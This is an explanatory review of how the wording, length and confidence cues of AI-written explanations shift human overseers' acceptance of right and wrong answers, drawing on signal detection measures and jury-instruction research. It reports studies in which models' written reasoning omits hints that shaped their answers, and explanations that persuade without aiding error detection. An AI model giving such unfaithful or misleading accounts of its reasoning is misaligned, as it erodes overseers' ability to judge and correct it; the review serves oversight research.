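# How the wording of AI explanations misleads the people who rely on them

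## What explanations are for, and how to tell when their wording misleads

An AI explanation is a text that gives reasons for something an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, an answer to a legal question, or a decision to refuse a loan. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write such texts fluently on almost any subject. People who check these systems often have little besides the explanation to judge by, because they cannot redo the work or follow the computation behind it. The explanation's wording (its length, vocabulary, how certain it sounds, and how much background it includes) can change what they believe about the system without giving them better grounds for the belief.

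An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept an AI system's output or predict what the system will do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers work at several levels: a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient in real time, a designer monitors the whole system for declining accuracy over many cases, and a hospital compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, an explanation does not help if it makes overseers feel better informed without improving their decisions.

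### The texts an overseer reads

The most familiar explanations are the reasons a model writes after its answer, which researchers call self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model generates these reasons by the same process as the answer, with no separate access to how it produced the answer.

Many current models also reason at length before they answer, but overseers usually cannot see this reasoning, though they may assume they can. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for Claude, the visible text is a summary written by a different model, no setting returns the original, and the newest models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study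 of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, does not score such summaries because they are at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest. A summary's orderly and confident tone may come from the model that wrote the summary.

Other explanations start from numbers. Feature-attribution methods score how much each word or measurement in the input contributed to an output, and a language model can turn the scores into prose for readers who could not interpret them. Herrewijnen and colleagues see a use for this, but warn that the prose can overstate what the scores show, omit some of them or include invented causes. They also expect developers, regulators and the people affected to use explanations as audit material after the event. An auditor may read an explanation months later, when the patient or applicant is not present, and so depends on its wording more than the radiologist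 does.

A model writes a new text for each explanation, so nobody can approve the texts in advance. An organisation can instead choose and test the explanation format, which is the fixed pattern of length, order, hedging words and content that the texts follow.

### Two predictions

Suppose a model rejects a loan application, with the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. One overseer wants to know whether the rejection is right under the bank's rules. Another wants to know what the model would do if the same applicant earned 20% more or lived in a different postcode. Both are predicting the answer from the same explanation, which can work well for one of them and badly for the other.

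A reader who wants to judge whether an answer is right can treat the explanation as an argument. If it sets out the arithmetic and the arithmetic is sound, the answer is justified, whatever happened inside the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations this way. An explanation helps a reader predict the model's behaviour only if it gives the reasons that drove the output, and enough of them. Researchers check this with simulation tests, in which a reader predicts the model's output on a new or altered input. An explanation can fail such a test without saying anything false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's reasoning names no wrong cause but gives no basis for predicting what the model did.

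In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, such as a physician's choice whether to order a biopsy. They prove that an ideally rational reader who already has the inputs and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Any benefit must therefore come from helping real readers, who have limited time and skill, extract information they would otherwise miss. The same limits leave those readers open to the effects of wording. The benefit is also far from assured. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

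### Unfaithful and misleading

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces people.

Such accounts are common. *Lie to Me* (2026) planted hints in questions and analyzed the cases where the hint had influenced the model's answer. Across 12 models, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 such cases (69.7%), and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also depended on the grading method. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, one method gave 81.0% and another 71.9%. Some uncertainty of this sort is unavoidable because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe the decision process directly and researchers have to measure faithfulness through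 proxies.

An explanation misleads when it pushes its reader toward a wrong conclusion, which it can do even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray when the patient has heart failure. Its explanation is that there is a shadow in the lower lung and that pneumonia often produces such shadows. Both statements are true, and these features did drive the output, so the explanation is accurate and faithful. But it makes a hurried doctor more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Conversely, a model may guess a result and then write a valid proof of it, which misrepresents how the model reached the answer but is still an excellent reason to accept it.

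Jacovi and Goldberg, with legal consequences in mind, say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For an overseer deciding whether one answer is right, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer does the same damage even if it is faithful. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), allows for this by defining plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

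### Measuring belief and discrimination

Experimenters can measure misleading wording without looking inside the model. They collect answers already known to be right or wrong, attach explanations, and ask readers to accept or reject each answer. They then calculate correct acceptance, the share of right answers that readers accept, and false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that readers accept.

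Neither rate means much alone, since a reader who accepts everything scores 100% on both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s for judgements from noisy evidence, separates how well a reader tells right advice from wrong from how readily they accept advice in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argued for applying it to overseers, whose task they treat as detecting errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, ask instead whether people follow right advice and wrong advice, the convention used here.

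The theory assumes that each answer, with its explanation, leaves the reader with an impression of some strength that the answer is right. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The reader accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

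d′ = z(correct acceptance) − z(false acceptance)

c = −½ [z(correct acceptance) + z(false acceptance)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value of c is positive for a reader who tends to reject and negative for one who tends to accept, so a fall in c means the reader has become more ready to accept. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no z value, so analysts adjust them slightly, for instance by treating 25 acceptances out of 25 as 24.5.

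The share of correct decisions is no substitute for d′, because it also depends on c. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test for faces. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The second, who is readier to call a face old, has rates of 98% and 50%. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second.

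Many experiments ask for a probability in place of a yes or no. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the judgements into M bins by confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|, summed over m = 1 to M

In bin m, nₘ is the number of judgements, confₘ is their average confidence and accₘ is the share of answers that were right. N is the total number of judgements. A score of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The score doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

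The area under the curve, or AUC, measures discrimination in confidence ratings. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike d′, AUC does not assume bell curves of equal width. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read the default explanations of three models, all since superseded, reached an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so much of the available information about likely errors did not reach the readers.

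Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. If half of a model's answers are right, a reader who gives every answer a 50% chance of being right has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, and is no use as an overseer because they cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### A reworded explanation

In an invented example, two similar groups of readers judge the same 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. One group sees terse explanations. The other sees smoother, fuller ones that add no information about whether the answers are right. For simplicity, readers in both groups give every answer they accept an 80% chance of being right and every answer they reject a 30% chance.

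| | Terse version | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 50 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 31 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Average confidence | 50% | 60% |
| d′ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| AUC | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Correct decisions | 119 of 200 | 119 of 200 |

Readers now recognise many more right answers, but they also accept 19 more wrong ones, which a developer could leave out by reporting only the top row. Average confidence has risen to ten points above the model's actual accuracy of 50%, while d′ and AUC are unchanged. The calibration error has barely changed, because readers of the terse version trusted some answers too much and others too little, while readers of the reworded version mostly trust them too much.

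Wording therefore misleads when it changes how much people believe an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, or when it makes them worse at telling the two apart. This includes wording that makes people more doubtful, such as a disclaimer that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

Leaning towards acceptance does help when the AI is more accurate than the person, as Berger and colleagues show. At the acceptance rates in the table, the rewording would raise the share of correct decisions from 54% to 65% with a model that is right 80% of the time, but cut it from 65% to 54% with one that is right 20% of the time. The wording is the same in both cases, so the gain with the more accurate model is luck. An overseer can learn from a system's record of accuracy whether to trust it more or less.

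Such shifts also occur in real data. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Compared with no AI help, an AI recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between conditions, though this does not prove that d′ was unchanged. The analogy is imperfect because c here measures readiness to see a theme rather than to accept the AI's answer.

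People's readiness to accept advice can also be too low. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. When people's judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, giving a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. They could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly kept to their own view. Four of the datasets also had versions with explanations, but the explanations did not consistently change d′ or c.

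### Why compare with jury instructions and warning labels

Research on AI explanations is young, but two older literatures deal with a similar problem: one on judges' instructions to jurors about the law, the other on manufacturers' warnings on medicines and machines. In both cases, lay readers face a difficult text with a great deal at stake, and the text partly protects whoever wrote it. A judge wants an instruction that will survive an appeal, and a manufacturer wants a warning that will stand up in a lawsuit. A company that files AI explanations for auditors has a comparable motive. Researchers in both fields have also long used comprehension tests to measure what readers understood, instead of asking whether the text seemed clear. But jurors and overseers use what they read differently. A juror applies a rule that is correct for the juror's purposes, so understanding it better can only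 help. An overseer judges a source that may be wrong, and can understand a bad explanation perfectly and still be misled by it. In this respect, an AI explanation is more like a witness's testimony than a judge's instruction. Studies of instructions and warnings can therefore show which wording gets its content across, but testing whether readers then believe the right answers and doubt the wrong ones requires experiments in which some of the answers are wrong.

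## Difficult language and surplus material: evidence from jury instructions

At the end of a jury trial, the judge explains the law to the jurors, including what each side has to prove, how strong the proof must be, and what they may use a piece of evidence for. Reading these jury instructions aloud can take several hours. Since the 1970s, psychologists and linguists have tested how much of the instructions jurors understand, which wording makes them hard to follow, and how much a clearer version helps.

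### Drafting for the appeal court

A judge who misstates the law gives the losing side a ground for appeal, and often the only one, according to McKimmie, Antrobus and Baguley in *Objective and subjective comprehension of jury instructions in criminal trials*. Judges therefore write partly for the appeal court. Severance and Loftus reported in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (1982) that small changes in wording had led to successful appeals, so trial judges kept to phrases that a higher court had already approved, even if lay people found them hard to understand. Many US states publish pattern instructions, which are standard texts for all trials of a certain kind. Their language comes from statutes and past judgments, and they have to fit every possible case. Washington State's definition of "knowledge" contains five "or"s, and without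 them the drafters would have needed 24 separate versions.

Unclear instructions carry no comparable penalty. Steele and Thornburg, in *Jury Instructions* (1988), collected cases in which courts let a verdict stand although jurors had plainly misunderstood their instructions. In one Texas case, eight jurors swore that they had misunderstood the instruction on damages. In Missouri, an appeal court held that a trial judge who accurately answered a jury's question had erred by elaborating on an approved instruction. Severance and Loftus examined records of 405 jury trials in Washington State and found that 99 juries had sent the judge written questions. When a jury asked what an instruction meant, the judge usually told them to read it again, as one would expect given rulings like the one in Missouri.

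This caution may not even have provided much protection. Severance and Loftus cite an analysis of 2,049 Illinois Supreme Court cases in which pattern instructions had no reliable effect on the number of appeals or reversals, although they may have reduced reversals for misstating the law.

Habit is also a cause, since contracts and statutes have the same style. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes the style's survival mainly to convenience and tradition, because lawyers copy from templates that save time and seem less risky. Research described by MIT News found that lawyers themselves prefer plain English. The Living Library summarises writing experiments by the same researchers, in which 286 people took part. They found that people wrote in a more convoluted way when asked to write an official law. People seem to think that law ought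 to sound like this, whether or not the content requires it.

### What burdens the reader

*How Just Is Justice?* (Randall, 2019) analyzes a passage from California's old civil jury instructions: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." In 2003, California replaced it with "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." The new version is easier to understand even though it is one word longer.

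Four of the ten words in the old wording are negative: "failure", "misrecollection", "not" and "uncommon". The last two are the hardest because the listener has to cancel one against the other. Three of the ten are nominalisations, or nouns made from verbs. The verb "forget" needs a person who forgets and a thing they forget. With "recollection", the writer can leave out both, and the listener has to supply them.

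The old passage also uses rare words, though none of them is a legal term. In research that Randall cites, more than a quarter of former jurors could not define "inference", and more than half could not define "speculate". They had more trouble with legal terms such as "a preponderance of the evidence", which means that one side's evidence outweighs the other's. More than half thought it meant pondering the evidence slowly or looking at the exhibits.

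Two other burdens, passive verbs and embedded clauses, are frequent in the Massachusetts instruction on the standard of proof in civil cases. None of its 11 passives names who does the action. In a sentence such as "All the evidence must be considered", the object stands where listeners expect the subject, and they have to work out who should do the considering. An embedded clause interrupts another clause, as in "The jurors, after considering all of the evidence, must agree on a decision." Listeners have to keep "the jurors" in mind until they hear the verb. One sentence of the Massachusetts instruction has clauses nested four deep and also an interruption of this kind. Jurors also hear "a preponderance of the evidence" three times before they learn what it means.

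### What rewriting achieves

In *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Robert and Veda Charrow investigated which constructions make jury instructions hard to understand. They played 14 Californian civil instructions to 35 people called for jury service in Maryland and asked them to explain each one in their own words. They then removed the constructions that people had trouble with and tested the revised instructions on another 48 people. According to Steele and Thornburg, comprehension rose by 35% overall and by 93% for the instruction on agency, which concerns responsibility for what someone does on another's behalf.

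In *Juridic decisions in ignorance of the law or in light of it* (1977), Elwork, Sales and Alfini showed people a videotaped injury case, followed by Michigan's standard negligence instructions, a rewritten version, or no instructions. People who heard the standard version understood the law about as well as those who heard none, while the rewritten version improved understanding. Later accounts disagree on whether it also helped people apply the law to the case. Steele and Thornburg report fewer errors, but Severance and Loftus say there was no evidence of improvement.

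The same team's larger study, *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982), began with 314 paid volunteers from the voter rolls of Lincoln, Nebraska. An examiner questioned them one at a time. The score on the murder instructions rose from 51% to 66% after one rewrite and to 80% after a second. In a second test, 18 juries deliberated to a verdict, and then a few members of each jury answered questions.

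Severance and Loftus measured comprehension and application separately. They showed 216 students a one-hour burglary trial, followed by no instructions, the pattern instructions or a revised set. Two legal scholars had checked that the revised set still stated the law correctly, a step missing from the earlier projects. Comprehension errors fell from 29.3% with no instructions to 24.3% with the pattern text and 20.3% with the revised one, but the difference between the two texts was not statistically significant. The students also judged ten short fictional cases, which tested whether they could apply the law. They were right 56% of the time with no instructions, 61% with the pattern text and 68% with the revised one, and both increases were significant. Severance, Greene and Loftus later reported in *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand* (1984) that judges rated such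 revised instructions positively, so instructions can be made clearer without losing legal accuracy.

Steele and Thornburg, who had no training in linguistics, rewrote five Texas jury instructions to show that ordinary lawyers could do it. They played a mixture of old and new versions to 60 people waiting for jury service in Dallas. Each person heard an instruction once, without hearing a case, and then explained it. The share of legally important points that people explained correctly rose from 12.85% with the old versions to 23.59% with the new ones. (The article's text gives 24.59%, but only the lower figure makes the percentages in its table add up to 100.) People left out most of the other points and rarely got one wrong. These omissions may reflect poor memory as much as poor understanding.

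In Massachusetts, Randall's group has run a series of studies for the state's bar association. In the first, 58 students answered true/false questions after hearing either the current instructions or a plain English version. *Improving Jury Instructions* (Randall, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports scores of 77% for the current instructions and 84% for the plain English version. A study of 214 students then varied both the wording and whether people had the text in front of them. Randall repeated this study online with 389 people whose education was closer to that of real jurors.

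| Study | Readers and test | Standard text, % correct | Rewritten text, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* | Volunteers, questions on murder | 51 | 80 |
| | Volunteers, questions on burglary | 65 | 80 |
| | Jurors after deliberation | 40 | 78 |
| Severance and Loftus | Students, multiple choice | 76 | 80 |
| | Students, applying the law to new cases | 61 | 68 |
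| Steele and Thornburg | Potential jurors, own words | 13 | 24 |
| Randall | Students, true/false | 85 | 87 |
| | Online participants, true/false, listening only | 67 | 79 |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because guessing helps more on some tests than on others. Guessing alone scores 50% on true/false questions. If Randall's online listeners guessed whenever they did not know the answer, a score of 67% means they knew only about a third of the answers, and 79% means they knew a little under 60%.

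Rewriting helped in every row, but people still misunderstood a good deal. Proportional gains can hide this. Steele and Thornburg's greatest success was an instruction on "new and independent cause", where the share of points that people explained correctly rose from 5.83% to 29.67%. They present this as a gain of 408%, but people still failed to explain more than two-thirds of the points correctly.

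The gains also depended on the readers. Students had little trouble with most of the Massachusetts instructions and improved on only two of the six, whereas the online participants improved on all of them. An organisation that tests its texts on highly educated staff could therefore conclude that wording hardly matters. Randall's online participants gained as much from a written copy as from a rewrite. Reading along raised their score on the current instructions from 67% to 80%, and those who read along with the plain version scored 85%.

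### Is the language to blame, or the law?

The early experiments are evidence against the strong form of an objection many lawyers make, that the law itself is difficult and no rewriting can change this. The Charrows' conceptually difficult instructions improved along with the others, and Steele and Thornburg regarded "new and independent cause" as hard in concept as well as in wording.

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, attribute the difficulty of legal language to sentence structure. In a corpus of about 10 million words, they found far more embedded clauses, passives and rare jargon in contracts than in other kinds of English. They then gave 108 people contract excerpts with and without these features. People, including experienced readers, remembered and understood less of the excerpts that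 had them, and embedded clauses reduced recall the most. The proposed explanation is that a reader who is holding an unfinished clause in working memory has less capacity for the rest of the sentence. The study used contracts rather than jury instructions, but the effect could well be stronger for jurors, because a listener cannot go back to the start of a sentence.

Baguley, McKimmie and Masser (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a paper that Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* quotes at length. They set out to explain why simplifying instructions only sometimes improves comprehension, and why mock jurors understand rather little even afterward. Most methods of simplifying change several things at once. An everyday example, for instance, makes a legal concept easier to understand but also lengthens the text.

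To separate these effects, they gathered 121 instructions from 75 published studies with 12,184 participants, 72% of them university students. They coded each instruction for the difficulty of its language, the difficulty of its concepts, the amount of information, the proportion of supplementary material (text around the key points that the reader does not need for the decision), and whether jurors received it in writing. They also recorded whether the instruction pointed mainly towards conviction or acquittal. A definition of murder sets out what the prosecution must prove and so points towards conviction, while an explanation of the insanity defence points towards acquittal. If jurors apply an instruction, their verdicts should lean in the direction it points.

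Verdicts leaned the way the instruction pointed when the concepts were simple and the proportion of supplementary material was low, but not when the concepts were complex or the proportion was high. Simpler language, less text and a written copy did not affect whether verdicts leaned that way. Shorter instructions were associated with harsher verdicts, whichever way the instruction pointed. Baguley and colleagues suggest that jurors who have less to consider may feel less doubt.

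The length of an instruction is easy to confuse with the proportion of it that is supplementary. Suppose an instruction has 200 words, half of them supplementary. If an editor removes 80 supplementary words, only 17% of the remaining 120 are supplementary. If the editor instead cuts 40 words from each half, the instruction is also 120 words long, but half of it is still supplementary. On these findings, only the first edit should help jurors apply the law, although both might make verdicts harsher.

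These results are less certain than the large number of participants makes them seem, because Baguley and colleagues compared instructions across studies that also differed in the crime, the evidence and the participants. For instance, researchers who used short instructions may have tended to use cases with stronger evidence against the defendant, which would produce harsher verdicts even if length had no effect. Random assignment rules this out within a single experiment, but not in a comparison between experiments.

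These studies also inferred comprehension from verdicts. A juror can understand an instruction and refuse to follow it. For example, judges tell jurors to use a defendant's earlier convictions only to decide whether to believe his testimony. A juror may understand this and still think that a man with three burglary convictions probably committed the burglary he is now charged with. A juror can also misunderstand the law and reach the correct verdict by accident. Because verdicts are such an indirect measure of comprehension, the failure to find a benefit from simpler language is weak evidence against experiments that tested comprehension directly and found one.

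But those experiments have their own weakness, because the rewriters changed more than the language. Severance and Loftus had found that 29% of students doubted whether anyone could ever prove a person's intent, so they added a sentence saying that this is possible. Steele and Thornburg opened one instruction by saying that events often have many causes. The plain English version in Massachusetts explains who the plaintiff is and what to do if the evidence is evenly balanced. These additions all make the concepts easier to understand. So the experiments show that a good rewrite works, but they cannot show that shorter sentences and more common words would have worked alone. Randall did find that comprehension was lower for instructions with more passives and legal terms, but that correlation is based on only six instructions.

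The two positions can be reconciled. Readers can't take in what a text says when its sentences are tangled, and even once they have taken it in, they can't use it if the concepts are unfamiliar. Rewriting the sentences fixes only the first problem, which would explain why it reliably helps but still leaves so much misunderstanding.

The finding about supplementary material is plausible but rests only on a comparison across studies. The link between short instructions and harsh verdicts is equally uncertain, although Severance and Loftus's results are consistent with it. Their revised instructions were mostly longer than the pattern instructions, and only 1 of the 36 students who deliberated with them voted guilty, compared with 6 of 36 for the pattern instructions. But those six sat on the same mock jury and had persuaded each other, so their votes are close to a single observation.

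### Felt and shown understanding

Jurors report few difficulties. In a New South Wales survey that McKimmie and colleagues cite, 94.9% said they understood the judge's instructions "mostly" or "completely". In New Zealand, 85% of jurors found the instructions clear, and in the United Kingdom 94% said they were not difficult to follow. Laboratory tests, however, suggest that people may understand only about half of what they hear. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of this research, warns against relying on self-reports, because jurors overestimate both their memory of the evidence and their understanding of the law.

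These surveys and laboratory tests involved different people and different instructions. After 14 criminal trials in Brisbane in 2009, McKimmie and colleagues measured both how well jurors thought they understood the judge and how well they actually did. The same jurors rated their understanding of "beyond reasonable doubt" and the burden of proof, then explained each in their own words. For "beyond reasonable doubt", the average rating was 6.64 out of 7, but only 13 of the 33 jurors explained it correctly. Twenty explained the burden of proof correctly, and 11 explained both correctly. Those who got "beyond reasonable doubt" wrong often thought it meant no doubt at all, which is a stricter standard than the law sets.

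The sample is small, and only 22% of the jurors who received the questionnaire returned it. The respondents were probably not the most confused jurors, since 23 of the 33 described themselves as professionals and all spoke English as their first language. However, the test was demanding. Someone may apply a standard sensibly without being able to define it, and Queensland has no agreed alternative wording to mark answers against.

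Jurors' ratings of how well they understood "beyond reasonable doubt" did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of their explanations (r = −0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1). The two could still be related, because the average and spread of the ratings imply that practically every juror chose 6 or 7, and ratings that barely vary can hardly correlate with anything. The narrow range is also a problem for an organisation that wants to know whether its readers understand, because the ratings could not separate the 13 jurors who were right from the 20 who were not. For the burden of proof, where ratings varied more, the correlation was moderate (r = 0.41).

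Jurors who felt they understood "beyond reasonable doubt" better also rated the prosecution's case more highly (r = 0.42), but how accurately they explained the phrase was unrelated to that rating (r = 0.02). Jurors who felt surer about the burden of proof said they relied more on common sense and less on the defence's evidence.

McKimmie and colleagues explain this with a theory of persuasion in which people examine evidence only until they feel confident enough to decide. Jurors who feel they understand the law reach that point sooner, and since a guilty verdict requires confidence, less doubt should mean more convictions. But the causation could run the other way, because jurors who found the prosecution convincing may then have felt that the whole trial, including the law, was clear.

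If the theory is right, simplifying instructions raises jurors' felt understanding along with their actual understanding. If the feeling rises more, they may examine the evidence less carefully than before. McKimmie and colleagues did not vary the wording, so they could not test this, but they cite a study by Bornstein and Hamm (2012) in which simplified instructions made jurors more confident in their verdicts under some conditions. The added confidence may sometimes be deserved, since Severance and Loftus's revised text made students agree more strongly with correct applications of the law and also made them right more often.

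### What to expect of AI explanations

A language model can remove most of the difficulties described in this section on request. It can easily turn passives into actives, split long sentences and replace rare words, with no risk that the new wording will lead to an appeal. The jury research suggests that overseers will then understand more of an explanation, especially if they are not highly educated or are reading outside their field. It gives much less reason to expect that plain wording will help them with a concept they don't already understand.

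A model might advise a company to leave a lawsuit out of its annual accounts because the company will probably win. That explanation is easy to understand, but under international accounting standards, a company that expects to win need not set money aside and must still mention the claim in the notes unless the chance of having to pay is remote. A junior auditor who does not know that there are two thresholds will think she understands the explanation and may well accept bad advice. Plainer wording would not help her, but stating both thresholds would, even though it makes the explanation longer, as long as they are not buried in three paragraphs on the company's legal history.

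Plain wording alone may therefore raise felt understanding more than actual understanding. In signal detection terms, overseers would become readier to accept both right and wrong answers without getting better at telling them apart. This is a prediction by analogy, and experiments on AI explanations still need to test it, as they have begun to do for length. It also depends on the overseer's task. A juror needs confidence to convict, so whatever reduces doubt favours conviction. An overseer who has to sign off each answer similarly needs confidence to approve it. But where answers go through unless someone objects, the overseer needs confidence to object, and feeling that she understands the explanation may make her more willing to challenge it.

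## How the length of an explanation changes what readers believe

Language models tend to write long answers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on legal research questions, compares their answers with expert reference answers that average 536 words. Most models wrote far more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words. The extra text was mostly unneeded background and analysis of legal requirements that nobody disputed. A long answer gives an overseer more to check, but she may also take its length as a sign of thoroughness.

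### More confidence, no better judgement

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. They asked 301 people in the United States to estimate, for 40 questions each, the probability that an AI system had answered correctly. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

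The first 122 people saw the models' default explanations and reached an AUC of only about 0.6, as mentioned above. The other 179 saw explanations that expressed one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") at one of three lengths. The shortest version stated only the confidence in the answer and had a median of 9 words. Short explanations added a brief reason and had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. Long explanations had medians of 64 to 115 words.

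Readers were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence than if they did not. For short explanations compared with bare statements, the ratio was over 100. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Longer explanations did not make readers better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC, a measure of that ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The data were about four times more likely if the two did not differ than if they did.

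Readers who saw a bare statement were given no reasons, so they could only draw on what they already knew about the question. The design also lowered both figures, because the stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right and so moved ratings up or down at random. Even so, up to a hundred extra words of reasoning did not detectably help readers.

The model wrote each explanation from scratch, so the long ones contained more reasons than the short ones, and sometimes different reasons. For example, in a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long "not sure" explanation suggests that the carts might move in different directions, which is a bad reason to doubt a correct answer. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having a model write more, which is the choice a designer faces, rather than the effect of word count alone.

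The readers also knew little about the subjects. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the AI's help, they did about as well as the AI alone. Seeing a physics argument in full is of little use to someone who cannot check it, though it might help a physicist a lot. Readers who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at spotting errors, but those ratings may not reflect how much they actually knew.

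### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Since readers respond to expressions of confidence, Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if those expressions were based on the model's internal probability of being right. Under their rule, the explanation is worded as "not sure" when that probability is below a lower threshold, "sure" when it is above an upper threshold, and "somewhat sure" in between.

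They simulated this rule by taking the existing ratings from the 179 readers and keeping only those where the reader had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. For all three models, calibration error was lower and AUC was higher in this subset than with the default explanations. The evidence for the gain in AUC was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate for PaLM 2. But these readers had also seen many mismatched explanations, so the simulation cannot show whether they would have learned to give hedges more weight if every hedge had been reliable.

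Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right in 39% of those cases. They had learned which of the AI's answers to doubt but did not know enough to correct them. An overseer who can pass doubtful cases to a specialist has an easier task, because she only has to recognise them.

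### Is there a best length?

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that medium-length explanations may help people catch errors. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with an analysis and a yes/no conclusion by GPT-5, and asked whether the AI's response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. They sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The acceptance rates below are calculated from their statistical model's estimates.

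| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 75% | 46% | 69% |
| 95% interval for wrong answers accepted | 58–87% | 29–64% | 51–83% |
| d′ | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The difference in discrimination appears large, but it rests on only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length. Each wrong answer appeared at only one length, so the medium group may have contained the mistakes that were easiest to spot. The intervals are also wide, and those for short and medium responses overlap.

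Whether readers can catch a mistake also depends on the kind of error. In this study, the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, so a reader could catch the mistake without knowing the subject, and one participant noticed "a switch at the end". A reader could not catch a mistake this way if the conclusion followed from a false premise. The study also doesn't support recommending a word count, since its longest response was less than a third as long as the average expert answer in *Legal Research Bench*.

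Larger studies have not settled the question. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much it persuaded them. But the researchers were varying how personal and how warm the answers were. Personalising the answers added only 21 words, and the analysis could not separate the effect of those words from that of the personalising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a bare answer made people more likely to adopt it, whether it was right or wrong. One participant said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". This agrees with the difference Steyvers and colleagues found between bare statements and short explanations, but it concerns the presence of an explanation rather than its length.

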